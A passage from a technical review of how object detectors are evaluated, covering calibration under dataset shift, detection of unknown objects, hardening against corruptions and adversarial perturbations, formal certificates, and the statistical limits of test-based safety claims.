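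Here |B| is the number of predictions in a bin and |E| is the total number of predictions. The sum includes "background" and the less likely classes of each box. The less likely classes matter when, for example, a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter rider", because a planner may need both numbers.

For the shifted test, the researchers took images of the same classes from another collection, Open Images. They did this for a set with two animals (giraffe and elephant) and a set with ten traffic classes:

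| Classes | Detector | mAP, COCO | mAP, Open Images | Error, COCO | Error, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | DETR | 70.1 | 71.8 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| Animals | Faster R-CNN | 63.9 | 64.8 | 0.140 | 0.112 |
| Traffic | DETR | 48.8 | 38.1 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 47.3 | 38.7 | 0.085 | 0.150 |

Calibration became worse on the traffic images and better on the animals. The animals in the Open Images set were about 50% larger, with fewer in each image, so this shift made the task easier. We therefore can't predict from a change of dataset alone whether scores will become less trustworthy. Huseljic and colleagues also measured the detectors' uncertainty by plotting how evenly each one spread its probability over the classes. The plots for the two traffic sets looked alike, so they didn't reveal that calibration had become worse.

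Whether scores are too high or too low also depends on the stage at which one reads them. On the animal images, Faster R-CNN's raw scores for giraffes and elephants were too low, but after it removed low-scoring boxes and duplicates, the remaining scores were too high. The raw output also had a smaller calibration error (0.077 against 0.140 on COCO), but this may be partly because it contains many easy background boxes, which lower the average. If one considers only the most likely class of each box, the raw output has the larger error on COCO (0.080 against 0.061).

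In a small follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of DETR with more weight on the background class. Calibration improved and mAP rose slightly, but they did not test whether the improvement holds under distribution shift.

These results concern only class probabilities. A box can have the right class and a reliable probability but still be in the wrong place. Some detectors also predict a spread for each edge of the box, which needs its own calibration. Suppose a detector predicts a standard deviation of 4 pixels for the left edge of a car, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The true edge should then be within 6.6 pixels of the predicted edge 90% of the time. If fog doubles the actual standard deviation to 8 pixels and the predicted one doesn't change, the true edge is within that range only 59% of the time, even though the class probability may still be perfectly calibrated.

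Predicted false-alarm rates need the same check. Becker and colleagues also used their monitor to find as many people as possible while allowing at most 0.1 false positives per image. With the monitor's uncorrected predictions, the false-positive rate exceeded 0.1 in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After the researchers tightened the internal limit using labelled validation images, YOLOv10-Nano stayed within the allowed rate in every condition, with a mean recall of 0.462, compared with 0.438 for a fixed threshold strict enough for the worst condition. But when the allowed rate was 0.2, the same procedure still exceeded it in an average of 4.3 conditions for YOLOv10-m and 5.7 for YOLO11-m, even though the monitor had trained on these kinds of degradation.

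### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods are meant to estimate a detector's accuracy directly from unlabelled images, and Becker and colleagues mention three. *ROMA* (2023) predicts accuracy during use so that a system can choose between detectors. *Label-free robustness estimation of object detection CNNs for autonomous driving applications* (2021) uses the detector's sensitivity to perturbations. *Automated model evaluation for object detection via prediction consistency and reliability* (2025) uses the consistency of its predictions together with signs that they are reliable. Sensitivity and consistency are measured because if a slight change to an image makes a box disappear, the detector probably had weak evidence for it.

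However, stable output can be wrong, as with the half-hidden car that the detector missed at every fog severity. Conversely, a box can disappear because its score falls just below the threshold, even if the detector still ranks it above every false box. A consistency measure is useful only where earlier tests on labeled data have shown that instability and errors occur together.

The scores alone may also contain too little information. Becker and colleagues trained one version of their monitor on 41 statistics of the scores, such as a histogram and the ten highest values. Its average curve error was 0.109, hardly better than the 0.121 from always predicting the average curve. The version that used internal features reached 0.044. The researchers tried only this one summary of the scores, so others might work better.

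A *runtime monitor* can avoid the detector's output altogether and check the image instead. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker and colleagues argue that an absence of detections is no evidence of reliable perception, because a badly degraded image may produce few boxes or none. They train a small network on the detector's features to place images with the same mixture of degradations close together, whatever the images show. The average position of clean images serves as a reference point. The degradation score of a new image is

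$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

where z is the position of the image and μ the reference, both scaled to length one. The system raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, which the developers set so that only a chosen share of clean images would trigger it. A new camera may require a new limit.

Such an alarm indicates that the image is degraded, but not how much the degradation reduces the detector's performance. In the YOLOv10-Nano tests, changes in brightness lowered F1 by less than 0.03 and barely changed the best threshold, while pixelation cut F1 by more than half. An alarm that responded equally to both would often stop a system that was working well. A clean photograph of an unfamiliar animal, however, should not raise an alarm.

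### Why mAP does not register unknown objects

Evaluators calculate mean average precision (mAP) only over the classes that a detector was trained to detect. They don't annotate other objects, so ignoring an unknown object doesn't lower a detector's mAP. If the detector labels an unknown object, such as a sheep, as a dog, the box counts as a false positive for "dog". However, the test can only reveal this error if its images contain sheep, and a false positive with a low confidence score barely changes AP.

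Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, show how large the gap can be. They trained three detectors on the same street scenes and tested them on three collections of unusual objects on or near roads. The table gives mAP on the known classes and the share of unusual objects that each detector found:

| Detector | mAP, known classes | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
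|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 42.2 | 25.5% | 60.9% | 28.7% |
| VOS | 42.0 | 2.9% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| SynOE-OD | 40.6 | 85.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

VOS (2022) is a training method intended to help a detector recognise unknown objects, and SynOE-OD is the researchers' own method. The first two detectors differ by only 0.2 points of mAP, but the first put boxes on almost nine times as many obstacles in RoadObstacle as the second. SynOE-OD found the most objects in two of the three collections, but would be rejected if the choice were based on mAP.

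The first row needs to be read with caution because the researchers counted any box that detector placed on an unusual object as a find, even though its label was necessarily wrong. The detector also produced 6,772 false positives on RoadAnomaly, compared with 1,222 for SynOE-OD. Some of the 6,772 may be correct boxes on ordinary cars, since the test counted every box as a detection of an unusual object.

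Low confidence does not reliably reveal unknown objects either. Huseljic and colleagues ran their detectors on images that contained none of COCO's 80 classes. The detectors assigned almost everything to the background with high probability, rather than making the uncertain predictions the researchers had hoped for. A driving system that relied on such predictions would be unable to distinguish an unknown object from an empty road.

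### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall

Most research on unknown objects starts from the boxes a detector has already drawn. A method gives each box a familiarity score, which should be high for known objects and low for unknown ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures of how well the score separates them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

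The second measure, *FPR95*, uses a single cutoff, set so that 95% of the known objects pass. It is the share of unknown objects that also pass. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) explain in *SAM3-O2D2* that a "false positive" here is an unknown object that the method accepts as known. In ordinary detection, the term means a box with no matching object.

Suppose a detector draws 20 boxes on known objects, 19 with a familiarity score of 0.8 and one with 0.2, and five boxes on unknown objects, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A cutoff of 0.8 keeps 19 of the 20 known objects and one of the five unknown objects, so FPR95 is 20%. There are 100 possible pairs of a known and an unknown object. Each of the 19 high-scoring known objects scores higher than four unknown objects, and the remaining known object scores higher than one, so AUROC is (19 × 4 + 1)/100, or 77%.

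Suppose the scenes contained 50 unknown objects and the detector had put boxes on only these five. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 changes, because the other 45 objects have no score. But the system flags only four of the 50, or 8%. In general, the share of unknown objects it flags at this cutoff is the share it boxed multiplied by (1 − FPR95). A report that gives only AUROC and FPR95 leaves out the share boxed.

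*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) follows the usual practice of evaluating only boxes above a confidence threshold, which is 0.57 for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC. Unknown objects whose boxes score below the threshold don't count, so a stricter threshold can change the result even when the method stays the same.

### From SAFE to comparisons by box size

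In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) attached a small network to a trained Faster R-CNN. For each box, the network takes features from four backbone layers that the researchers expected to react strongly to unfamiliar input. They had no unknown objects to train it on, so they trained it to distinguish ordinary training images from copies with small adversarial pixel changes. FPR95 was 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for VOS, when the known classes came from PASCAL VOC and the unknown objects from Open Images.

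This was a large advance in 2022, but the result depended on the test. With unknown objects from COCO, SAFE's FPR95 was 36.3%, and its AUROC of 87.0% was lower than VOS's 89.0%. SAFE did not change the detector, so it could not add a box around an object that Faster R-CNN had missed.

PLUM, the method of Lee and colleagues, needs no extra training. It averages the features of the last backbone stage inside a box and measures how far they are from the average features of each known class. A small car and a large car can have quite different distances, so PLUM compares a box only with known boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the image border separately. If n such reference boxes are available, the rank of a new box is

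$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference boxes that score no higher}}{n + 1}$$

and the method flags the object as unknown if u is below a chosen level, such as 5%. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave it a rank of 0.002, and gave a real horse 0.92.

On the driving dataset BDD100K, a single cutoff for all boxes, with a target of 5%, wrongly flagged 0 to 36.6% of known objects as unknown, depending on their size and position. PLUM narrowed this range to 2.6% to 5.8%. In theory the rate can't exceed the target, but only if the reference and new boxes are statistically interchangeable. Fog would break that condition. A known car in fog may have features unlike those of any reference car, so the method could flag it as unknown.

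Lee and colleagues tested all three methods with the same type of backbone:

| Known classes | Unknown objects from | VOS: FPR95 | SAFE: FPR95 | PLUM: FPR95 | SAFE: AUROC | PLUM: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 46.4% | 51.1% | 44.2% | 78.6% | 91.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | Open Images | 54.4% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 45.9% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
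| BDD100K | Open Images | 37.0% | 14.0% | 13.9% | 95.3% | 97.5% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every row, but SAFE has a lower FPR95 in two of them. FPR95 is the relevant figure for a system that must accept 95% of known objects. On the hardest pairing, even PLUM accepts 44% of the unknown objects that the detector boxed.

*SAM3-O2D2* checks the detector's labels with SAM3, a large general model that finds objects named in a text prompt. If the detector labels an object a cow, the method prompts SAM3 to find cows. If SAM3 finds none at that location, the method treats the object as unknown. It outperformed earlier methods that also need no training for the task, but it too checks only objects that the detector has boxed.

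### Problems with the standard benchmark

In all these tests, the known and unknown objects come from different image collections, so a method could score well by recognising the style of a collection instead of the object. Lee and colleagues checked their own method, PLUM, for this by placing boxes on empty background. With no object in the box, AUROC should be 50%. It stayed within six points of that for three of the four pairings, but reached 73.5% for PASCAL VOC against Open Images. Some of PLUM's 94.5% on that pairing may come from recognising the collection instead of the object.

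The benchmark's labels are also crude. Each evaluated box counts as a known or unknown object depending on which collection its image comes from, even if the box surrounds a patch of wall. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 that counted known objects in the supposedly unknown collections. The benchmark penalizes a method that correctly accepts such an object. They also cite a study in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared once known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

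Known and unknown objects also never share an image in this benchmark, although they constantly do on a road. Görnhardt and colleagues found that their method worked best when it required an IoU of only 0.1 between SAM3's box and the detector's box. They warn that this result may not carry over to other tests. If a real cow stood beside an elephant that the detector had labelled "cow", SAM3's box on the cow might overlap the detector's box on the elephant enough to confirm the wrong label.

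### Training a detector to box unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues tested on street scenes in which known and unknown objects can appear together, and they counted an unknown object as missed if no box covered it. AUROC and FPR95 require separate sets of known and unknown examples, so the researchers instead calculated AP for a single class called "unknown".

VOS does poorly here because it trains only the part of the detector that labels boxes, so it can't help when an object has no box. SynOE-OD adds "unknown" to the detector's list of classes and trains the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. An image generator inserts unusual objects, such as a penguin, into street scenes. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO then draws an exact box around each one and checks that it isn't a familiar object, such as a car. The training set contained 15,604 of these unusual objects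 and 82,197 ordinary ones.

The improvement came with a loss of 1.6 points of mAP on known classes and a considerable number of false alarms. On LostAndFound, the detector found 1,245 of 1,928 objects and drew 2,565 false boxes, about two for every object it found. It also did less well on RoadAnomaly, where objects often stand close together, as in a flock of sheep. The training images contained at most three unusual objects each.

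Some of these objects were unknown only in relation to the street scenes. The detector in the table started from weights trained on COCO, whose 80 classes include sheep, so earlier training may have helped it find them. Scoring objects in COCO's classes separately from the rest would show how much of the improvement extends to objects the detector was never trained to classify.

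## Measuring what remains after a detector has been hardened

In SynOE-OD, training the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects removed about half of its misses on LostAndFound, but slightly increased its misses on RoadAnomaly and lowered its accuracy on known classes. All of these results matter in judging whether the training was worthwhile.

*Hardening* a detector means training or modifying it to resist some change in its input. Measuring the result requires running the same tests on the original and hardened detectors, including tests on clean images and on changes not used in the hardening.

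### The share of the loss that remains

Write P for the original detector's score and P′ for the hardened detector's. The share of the original loss that remains is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{clean}} - P'_{\text{test}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{test}}}$$

An R of 100% means that hardening did not improve the detector's performance on the changed images, and an R of 0% means that the hardened detector does as well on those images as the original did on clean ones.

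Michaelis and colleagues provide an early example from 2019. Their Faster R-CNN trained on both ordinary photographs and copies restyled as paintings saw none of the 15 test corruptions in training. The table compares its clean score and mPC with those of the detector trained on ordinary photographs alone:

| Benchmark | Clean, before | Clean, after | mPC, before | mPC, after | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
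| Pascal-C | 80.5 | 80.4 | 48.6 | 56.2 | 76% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 34.6 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 88% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 36.3 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 79% |

On COCO-C, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 15.9. Subtracting the hardened detector's mPC from its own clean score instead would give a loss of 14.2 points, or 78% of the original. This figure is lower than 15.9 only because the clean score also fell.

When a detector is trained only on restyled images, the choice of reference score reverses the conclusion. On COCO, 41% of the loss remains when measured from that detector's own low clean score, but 123% remains when measured from the original clean score. The second result correctly indicates that the detector got worse on corrupted images.

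The share of the loss that remains also varies with the test. In the thickest simulated fog, 58% remained after training on both kinds of image, but on real driving images the figure was 86% in snow and 88% at night. R is useless for rain because the original detector lost only 0.2 points on the rainy images. A change of the same size in the hardened detector's score would move R by 100 percentage points. Testers should always report the loss in points beside the percentage.

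The effect also depends on when in training the restyled images are used. Using them only to pre-train the backbone of an older version of Faster R-CNN, together with ordinary photographs, raised mPC on COCO-C from 15.5 to 16.0 and left 97% of the accuracy loss from corruption.

### Anti-aliasing and one-pixel shifts

Some measures of sensitivity do not use a score on clean images as a baseline. For example, ΔAP50 is the gap between a detector's best and worst AP50 over small shifts of the test images. Dividing the gap after hardening by the gap before gives the fraction that remains.

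Manfredi and Wang retrained Faster R-CNN with *anti-aliasing*, which applies a small blur in every layer of the backbone that shrinks the feature map. The blur spreads each feature over neighbouring positions, so the detector is less likely to lose it when it discards values. These are the results for shifts of up to one pixel:

| Faster R-CNN | Unshifted AP50 | Worst | Best | ΔAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
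| Original | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| With anti-aliasing | 58.7 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 4.6 |

After hardening, 72% of the sensitivity remains (4.6 / 6.4). The detector's accuracy on unshifted images barely changed. AP50 fell by 0.3 points, while the stricter COCO average rose from 37.6 to 37.8.

Anti-aliasing narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores by 1.8 points, lowering the best by 1.2 and raising the worst by 0.6. Any narrowing is useful to someone who wants steady output, but only the 0.6-point gain helps someone who needs a minimum level of accuracy.

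Manfredi and Wang call anti-aliasing a partial solution. Giving CenterNet a finer output map helped less, leaving 94% of the detector's ΔAP50 and lowering its ordinary AP from 34.6 to 33.4.

### A small repair tested on real images

The add-on that Pathak and colleagues designed for GLIP-T leaves the detector's existing weights unchanged. It adds a grid of trainable values to the feature maps in the backbone, especially in the early layers, and a block through which the layers exchange information. Training adjusts 2.4 million values, compared with 232 million when the whole detector is retrained.

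The researchers trained the add-on on driving images from BDD100K for most tests. For the face images of WiderFace, they trained it on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and for the drone images of VisDrone on another drone collection:

| Test images | Metric | Original | With add-on | Whole detector retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | AP50 | 31.4 | 55.2 | 66.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | mAP | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
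| Virtual KITTI 2 (rendered) | mAP | 20.9 | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| WiderFace | AP | 12.0 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| VisDrone | AP | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.7 |
| VisDrone | AP50 | 27.1 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| COCO | mAP | 46.6 | 33.4 | 3.0 |

On BDD100K, the dataset used to train the add-on, AP50 rose by 24.4 points in rain, but almost as much (23.4 points) under partly cloudy skies and less (18.9 points) in fog. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from learning what BDD100K's streets and labels look like.

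Without clean versions of the same scenes, one can't calculate what share of the loss from bad weather remains. The overall score on DAWN's bad-weather images is again misleading. The grid of trainable values, used without the exchange block, raised the score in each of the four weather types by 0.3 to 2.7 points but lowered the overall score by 1.3.

On the drone images, AP50 rose while AP, which includes stricter overlap requirements, fell. The detector apparently found more objects but placed its boxes less accurately. That may be acceptable for counting cars but not for measuring the distance between them.

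The add-on also lowered GLIP-T's COCO score by 13.2 points, more than a quarter of the original score. Retraining the whole detector did much more damage, nearly destroying its ability to find COCO's everyday objects. But even with the add-on, a user who needs GLIP-T to detect objects beyond traffic would lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for better results in fog. That user could switch the add-on off for other tasks, because it leaves the original weights in place.

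### When the test resembles the training

Suppose a detector loses 18 points under each of COCO-C's 15 corruptions, and its developers retrain it on images with added blur and noise. Seven of the 15 corruptions are blur or noise. If the loss falls to 6 points on those seven and to 16 on the other eight, the average loss is 11.3 points, or 63% of the original. On the eight unfamiliar corruptions, 89% of the original loss remains. The average therefore greatly understates how vulnerable the detector would be to a new kind of corruption.

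Recent studies report high scores after this kind of training. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) added random blur and noise to the training images of vehicle detectors for drones. All the detectors improved, keeping between 92.0% and 97.1% of their clean accuracy under synthetic degradations. The more of these test degradations resemble blur or noise, the less the scores indicate general robustness. The best model in *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark of camouflaged objects with eight corruptions, kept 92.3% of its clean performance. It combined corruption training with two other modifications, so the figure can't be credited to any one of them.

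Training a model twice can separate general robustness from familiarity with the test conditions. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) does this for a classifier that recognises faulty images. The full training recipe includes zooming out and changing the brightness over the same ranges as the tests, and a second version omits only those two groups of changes. The full recipe gives better results on clean images, but the researchers base their conclusions about robustness on the second version. They add that the blur and noise still in its training may have helped.

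The same comparison would suit object detectors, with one version trained on the full recipe and the other trained without the test corruption. The difference between their results on that corruption would show how much of the improvement requires having seen it in training. The developers could still deploy the version trained on the full recipe.

### Accuracy under a bounded worst-case search

The tests described so far use image changes chosen in advance. In a *bounded worst-case test*, researchers limit how much an image may change, search within that limit for a change that harms the detector, and measure the accuracy that remains. Such changes are called *adversarial perturbations*, and training on images that contain them is called *adversarial training*.

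The limit is usually either L∞ or L2. An L∞ limit caps the change in each colour value. With a limit of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, no value may move by more than about 3% of the range. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* calls the remaining mAP the *reliability measure*. It writes the limit above the name and the number of search steps below it, so the result for an L∞ limit of 8 and 20 steps is

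$$\ell_\infty\text{-ReM}_{20}^{8}$$

A perturbation limit can be too high for the measure to be useful. At an L∞ limit of 8, almost all the segmentation models in the study failed completely, so there was little difference between them to analyse. Plotting a detector's mAP at several limits would avoid this problem and show how quickly accuracy declines as the limit increases.

DetecBench found no correlation across object detectors between the reliability measure and the worst-corruption score. If this is right, a detector that copes well with snow and blur may be no better than others under a worst-case search, and developers have to test and improve reliability and worst-case performance separately. But DetecBench cautions that the worst-corruption scores are so low that they hardly allow any conclusion. When nearly every detector scores close to zero on one measure, a real correlation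 with another measure may not show up.

The study's matching results for average scores make this finding more credible. However, limited computing power kept the search from being run on Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, the two detectors with the best combination of clean accuracy and corruption results. The study also compares different detectors, so it can't show how hardening a single detector against worst-case changes would affect its corruption score.

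### A common test for hardened detectors

Published worst-case results are hard to compare. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies differ in their detectors, metrics, choice of classes, and whether they use all or part of a dataset. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a common test in which all detectors are trained on COCO and tested on the same PASCAL VOC 2007 images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

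The benchmark reports mAP and two other scores. The first is AP with all classes merged into one, which measures whether the detector still finds objects regardless of their labels. The second is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. If the merged AP stays steady while that share falls, the detector is still finding the objects but mislabeling them.

The benchmark also measures how much each image changed, because the stated limits are as unreliable as corruption severities. One method applies its limit to the finished image, while another applies it only to each step of the search. One set of images had colour changes of at most 7 but an LPIPS (distance between network features) of 0.19, while another had changes of up to 10 and an LPIPS of only 0.11. Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and visible above 0.3,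 though they describe this as an informal observation.

One study hardened YOLOv3 by fine-tuning it on perturbed images from PASCAL VOC. The right baseline is a copy fine-tuned on ordinary VOC images, because that alone raised mAP on one mildly perturbed set from 22.0 to 48.7, recovering half of the mAP originally lost.

The next table uses that copy, which scores 75.8 on clean images, as the "before" detector. The last three columns give the share of its loss that remains under perturbations that mainly cause wrong labels, that disrupt both labels and boxes, or that add false boxes:

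| Perturbations used in training | Clean mAP | Wrong labels | Labels and boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 68.7 | 21% | 39% | 93% |
| Labels and boxes | 73.5 | 47% | 10% | 87% |
| False boxes | 74.1 | 83% | 72% | 24% |
| ¾ labels and boxes, ¼ wrong labels | 73.0 | 23% | 10% | 71% |

Each of the first three detectors does best on the kind of perturbation it was trained on. A developer who trained a detector on false boxes and tested it only on false boxes would report that 24% of the weakness remains, although 72% to 83% remains under the other two kinds. Training on a mix of two kinds helped with both and lowered the score on clean images by only 2.8 points, but 71% of the loss from false boxes, which were not in the mix, remained.

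Robustness also transferred poorly from mild to strong perturbations of the same kind. Training on mild label-changing perturbations, with a limit of 10, lowered the score on clean images by only 0.4 points, but it left 77% of the loss caused by perturbations with a limit of 50.

All these shares may be too low, because Winter and colleagues seem to have created the test images once, using detectors that had not been hardened. One hardened YOLOv3 scored slightly higher on a mildly perturbed set (73.9) than on clean images (73.5), which would be surprising if the search for damaging changes had targeted that detector. Repeating the search on each hardened detector would probably find more damaging changes.

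DINO, an end-to-end detector with a Swin-L backbone, looks like the most robust detector in the benchmark, but its worst case is also unknown because the researchers never ran a search on it. They tested it only on images found by searching on other detectors. It lost between 0.7% and 40.2% of its mAP on these images, while several other detectors lost more than 90% in some tests. DINO's largest loss came from images made for Mask R-CNN, which also has a Swin backbone and lost 99.4% of its own mAP on them. A transformer backbone therefore does not protect a detector by itself.

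### Why a failed search gives no guarantee

A search that finds nothing can't rule out a weakness unless it covers every permitted image. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. Under an L∞ limit of 8, each number can take up to 17 values, which allows as many as 17^921,600 images. A search with 20 steps examines about 20 of them. The search is guided, so it does far better than random guessing, but it can still stop at a harmful change that isn't the most harmful one.

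The mAP that a search leaves is therefore an upper limit on the true worst case:

$$P_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon) \le P_{\text{found}}(\epsilon)$$

where ε is the limit on the change. In one of Winter and colleagues' tests, perturbations tuned to Faster R-CNN lowered its mAP by 67.1%. Perturbations tuned to YOLOv3, with the same method and the same limit, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 72.5%. The search aimed specifically at Faster R-CNN had evidently missed its worst case.

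Small technical differences can make a detector look robust. Perturbations made for one implementation of YOLOv3 reduced its mAP from 78.7 to 1.9, but the same kind of perturbation reduced another implementation's mAP only from 75.8 to 59.5. In one test, DETR's mAP rose from 13.2 to 66.6 after the researchers resized the perturbed images to their original dimensions. Reports of worst-case results should therefore include the exact software and image size, and the search for the worst case should run on the complete system that will be used.

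DetecBench uses only generic search methods that work on every detector, and acknowledges that these may overlook weaknesses specific to detection. Testers can gain some confidence in a score by running longer searches, starting from different points, and trying images made to fool other detectors. If any of these lowers the score further, the first search was inadequate, but even if none does, the score is only an upper limit on the detector's worst-case performance.

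### What formal certificates cover

A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that some part of the output stays acceptable for every input change within a stated limit. Unlike a search for failures, it gives a lower bound on performance. One needs to know which detector it covers, which output it protects, and how large a change it allows.

*Formal verification* analyzes a network's calculations to prove that no permitted input can break a stated rule. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, uses a rule requiring that a bounding box's score for containing an object stay above a threshold and that its class not change. The study explains that checking such rules is NP-complete, so the work can grow extremely fast with network size. It considers verification infeasible in most cases for detectors as large as YOLOX.

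Researchers therefore verify much smaller networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes 52 by 52 images, which have less than a hundredth as many pixels as a 640 by 480 image. The network predicts five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in all. A test case passes if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence.

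This rule requires only one correct prediction, so it allows additional false boxes. It also applies to the network's raw output, so the detector can miss the object even though the certificate holds, if non-maximum suppression deletes the correct box in favour of a worse one.

According to *LipSSD* (2026), other researchers have put a bound on the worst-case IoU of a predicted box, but only for detectors that locate a single object. It also describes *median smoothing*, which covers both the coordinates and the classes of boxes under an L2 limit. Median smoothing runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added, and takes the median of each coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the image changes by at most ε, the new median must satisfy

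$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)} \le \text{new median} \le q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}$$

Here q is a percentile of the coordinate over the noisy copies of the original image, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, the two percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. If these percentiles for the left edge of a car are 97 and 104 pixels, no permitted change can move the median edge outside that range. Testers estimate the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

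The range is narrow only if the detector gives nearly the same box on many noisy copies of the same photograph. More noise allows a larger ε for the same pair of percentiles, but it also makes the objects harder to detect. The certificate covers only the smoothed detector, which must process each photograph many times.

Readers can easily overestimate the change that a certificate allows. Suppose it allows an L2 change of 1, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 640 by 480 image, this changes each value by about 0.001, or roughly a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 change of about 30. Fog at severity 3, which has a PSNR of 12.3 decibels, gives about 230. A certificate for an L2 change of 1 therefore can't support a claim that the detector is robust to fog.

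Limiting how much the network's output can change when its input changes is another way to obtain a certificate. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If K is 2 for a car's score, and the score is 0.3 above the confidence threshold, no L2 change smaller than 0.15 can push it below the threshold. *LipSSD* builds components with a constrained Lipschitz constant into a detector, but it tests the detector by search and does not claim a certificate.

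Certificates also exist for patches, which may change the pixels in a small area by any amount. Winter and colleagues describe two certification methods. DetectorGuard scans the image with a separate classifier to check for objects that a patch may have hidden, and ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image so that the detector can work without the patch. Both guarantees assume that only a limited area changes, so they do not cover a faint change across the whole image.

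## What a sensitivity study can and cannot prove about robustness

A certificate covers every image within a narrow limit. Sensitivity tests reach much further, into fog, snow and darkness, but only for the images that testers actually used. "Performance fell by eight points in these fog tests" is a fact about one detector and one set of images. "The detector is robust in use" is a claim about images that nobody has tested yet. To get from the fact to the claim, one has to assume that:

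- the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the detector;
- the testers know how often each condition occurs;
- a worse score means more harm;
- the tested model is the one in use.

A sensitivity study never has complete coverage. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a perception system over its whole range of operating conditions, because images can vary in too many ways. A neural network also learns from examples instead of a written specification, so the intended limits of its competence are not written down anywhere.

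Scores can also be a poor guide to harm. mAP gives a missed car just ahead the same weight as one parked far down the road. The stopping-distance test by Vassilev and colleagues comes closer to measuring danger, but they warn that their thresholds suit one manoeuvre and are not a universal safety benchmark. A lower threshold might be adequate for a warehouse robot but not for a fast car.

False alarms and misses can differ greatly in the harm they do. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its braking inquiry because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard. A few months earlier, the agency had stepped up an inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility. False detections can cause needless braking, but the unexpected braking in these Teslas may have had another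 cause.

The tested model can go out of date within weeks. Tesla has begun to install version 15 of its driver-assistance software, which has a new image-processing network. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports the company's claim that this network improves a "critical intervention" measure 25-fold, but gives no absolute figures. Whatever the true improvement, test results for version 14 no longer apply to cars with the update.

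### What a run of successes can show

Suppose testers draw n situations at random from the conditions of use, and the detector handles all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 972 tests, the number of scenarios in the main stop-sign experiment, the bound is 0.31%. A detector that misses one sign in every 324 would still have a 5% chance of passing all 972 tests. In a car that passes ten stop signs a day, that detector would miss about one a month.

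Failures raise the bound:

| Failures in 972 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 0.51% | 1.08% |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent tests without a failure, so testing alone becomes impractical for rare and serious failures.

### Why a grid or a set of copies doesn't count as n tests

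The bound of 0.31% doesn't apply to the stop-sign detectors because they failed some of the 972 scenarios. It wouldn't have applied even if they had passed them all, because the formula requires random draws from the conditions of use. The testers chose the scenarios as a regular grid, with the same simulated sign and road in all of them.

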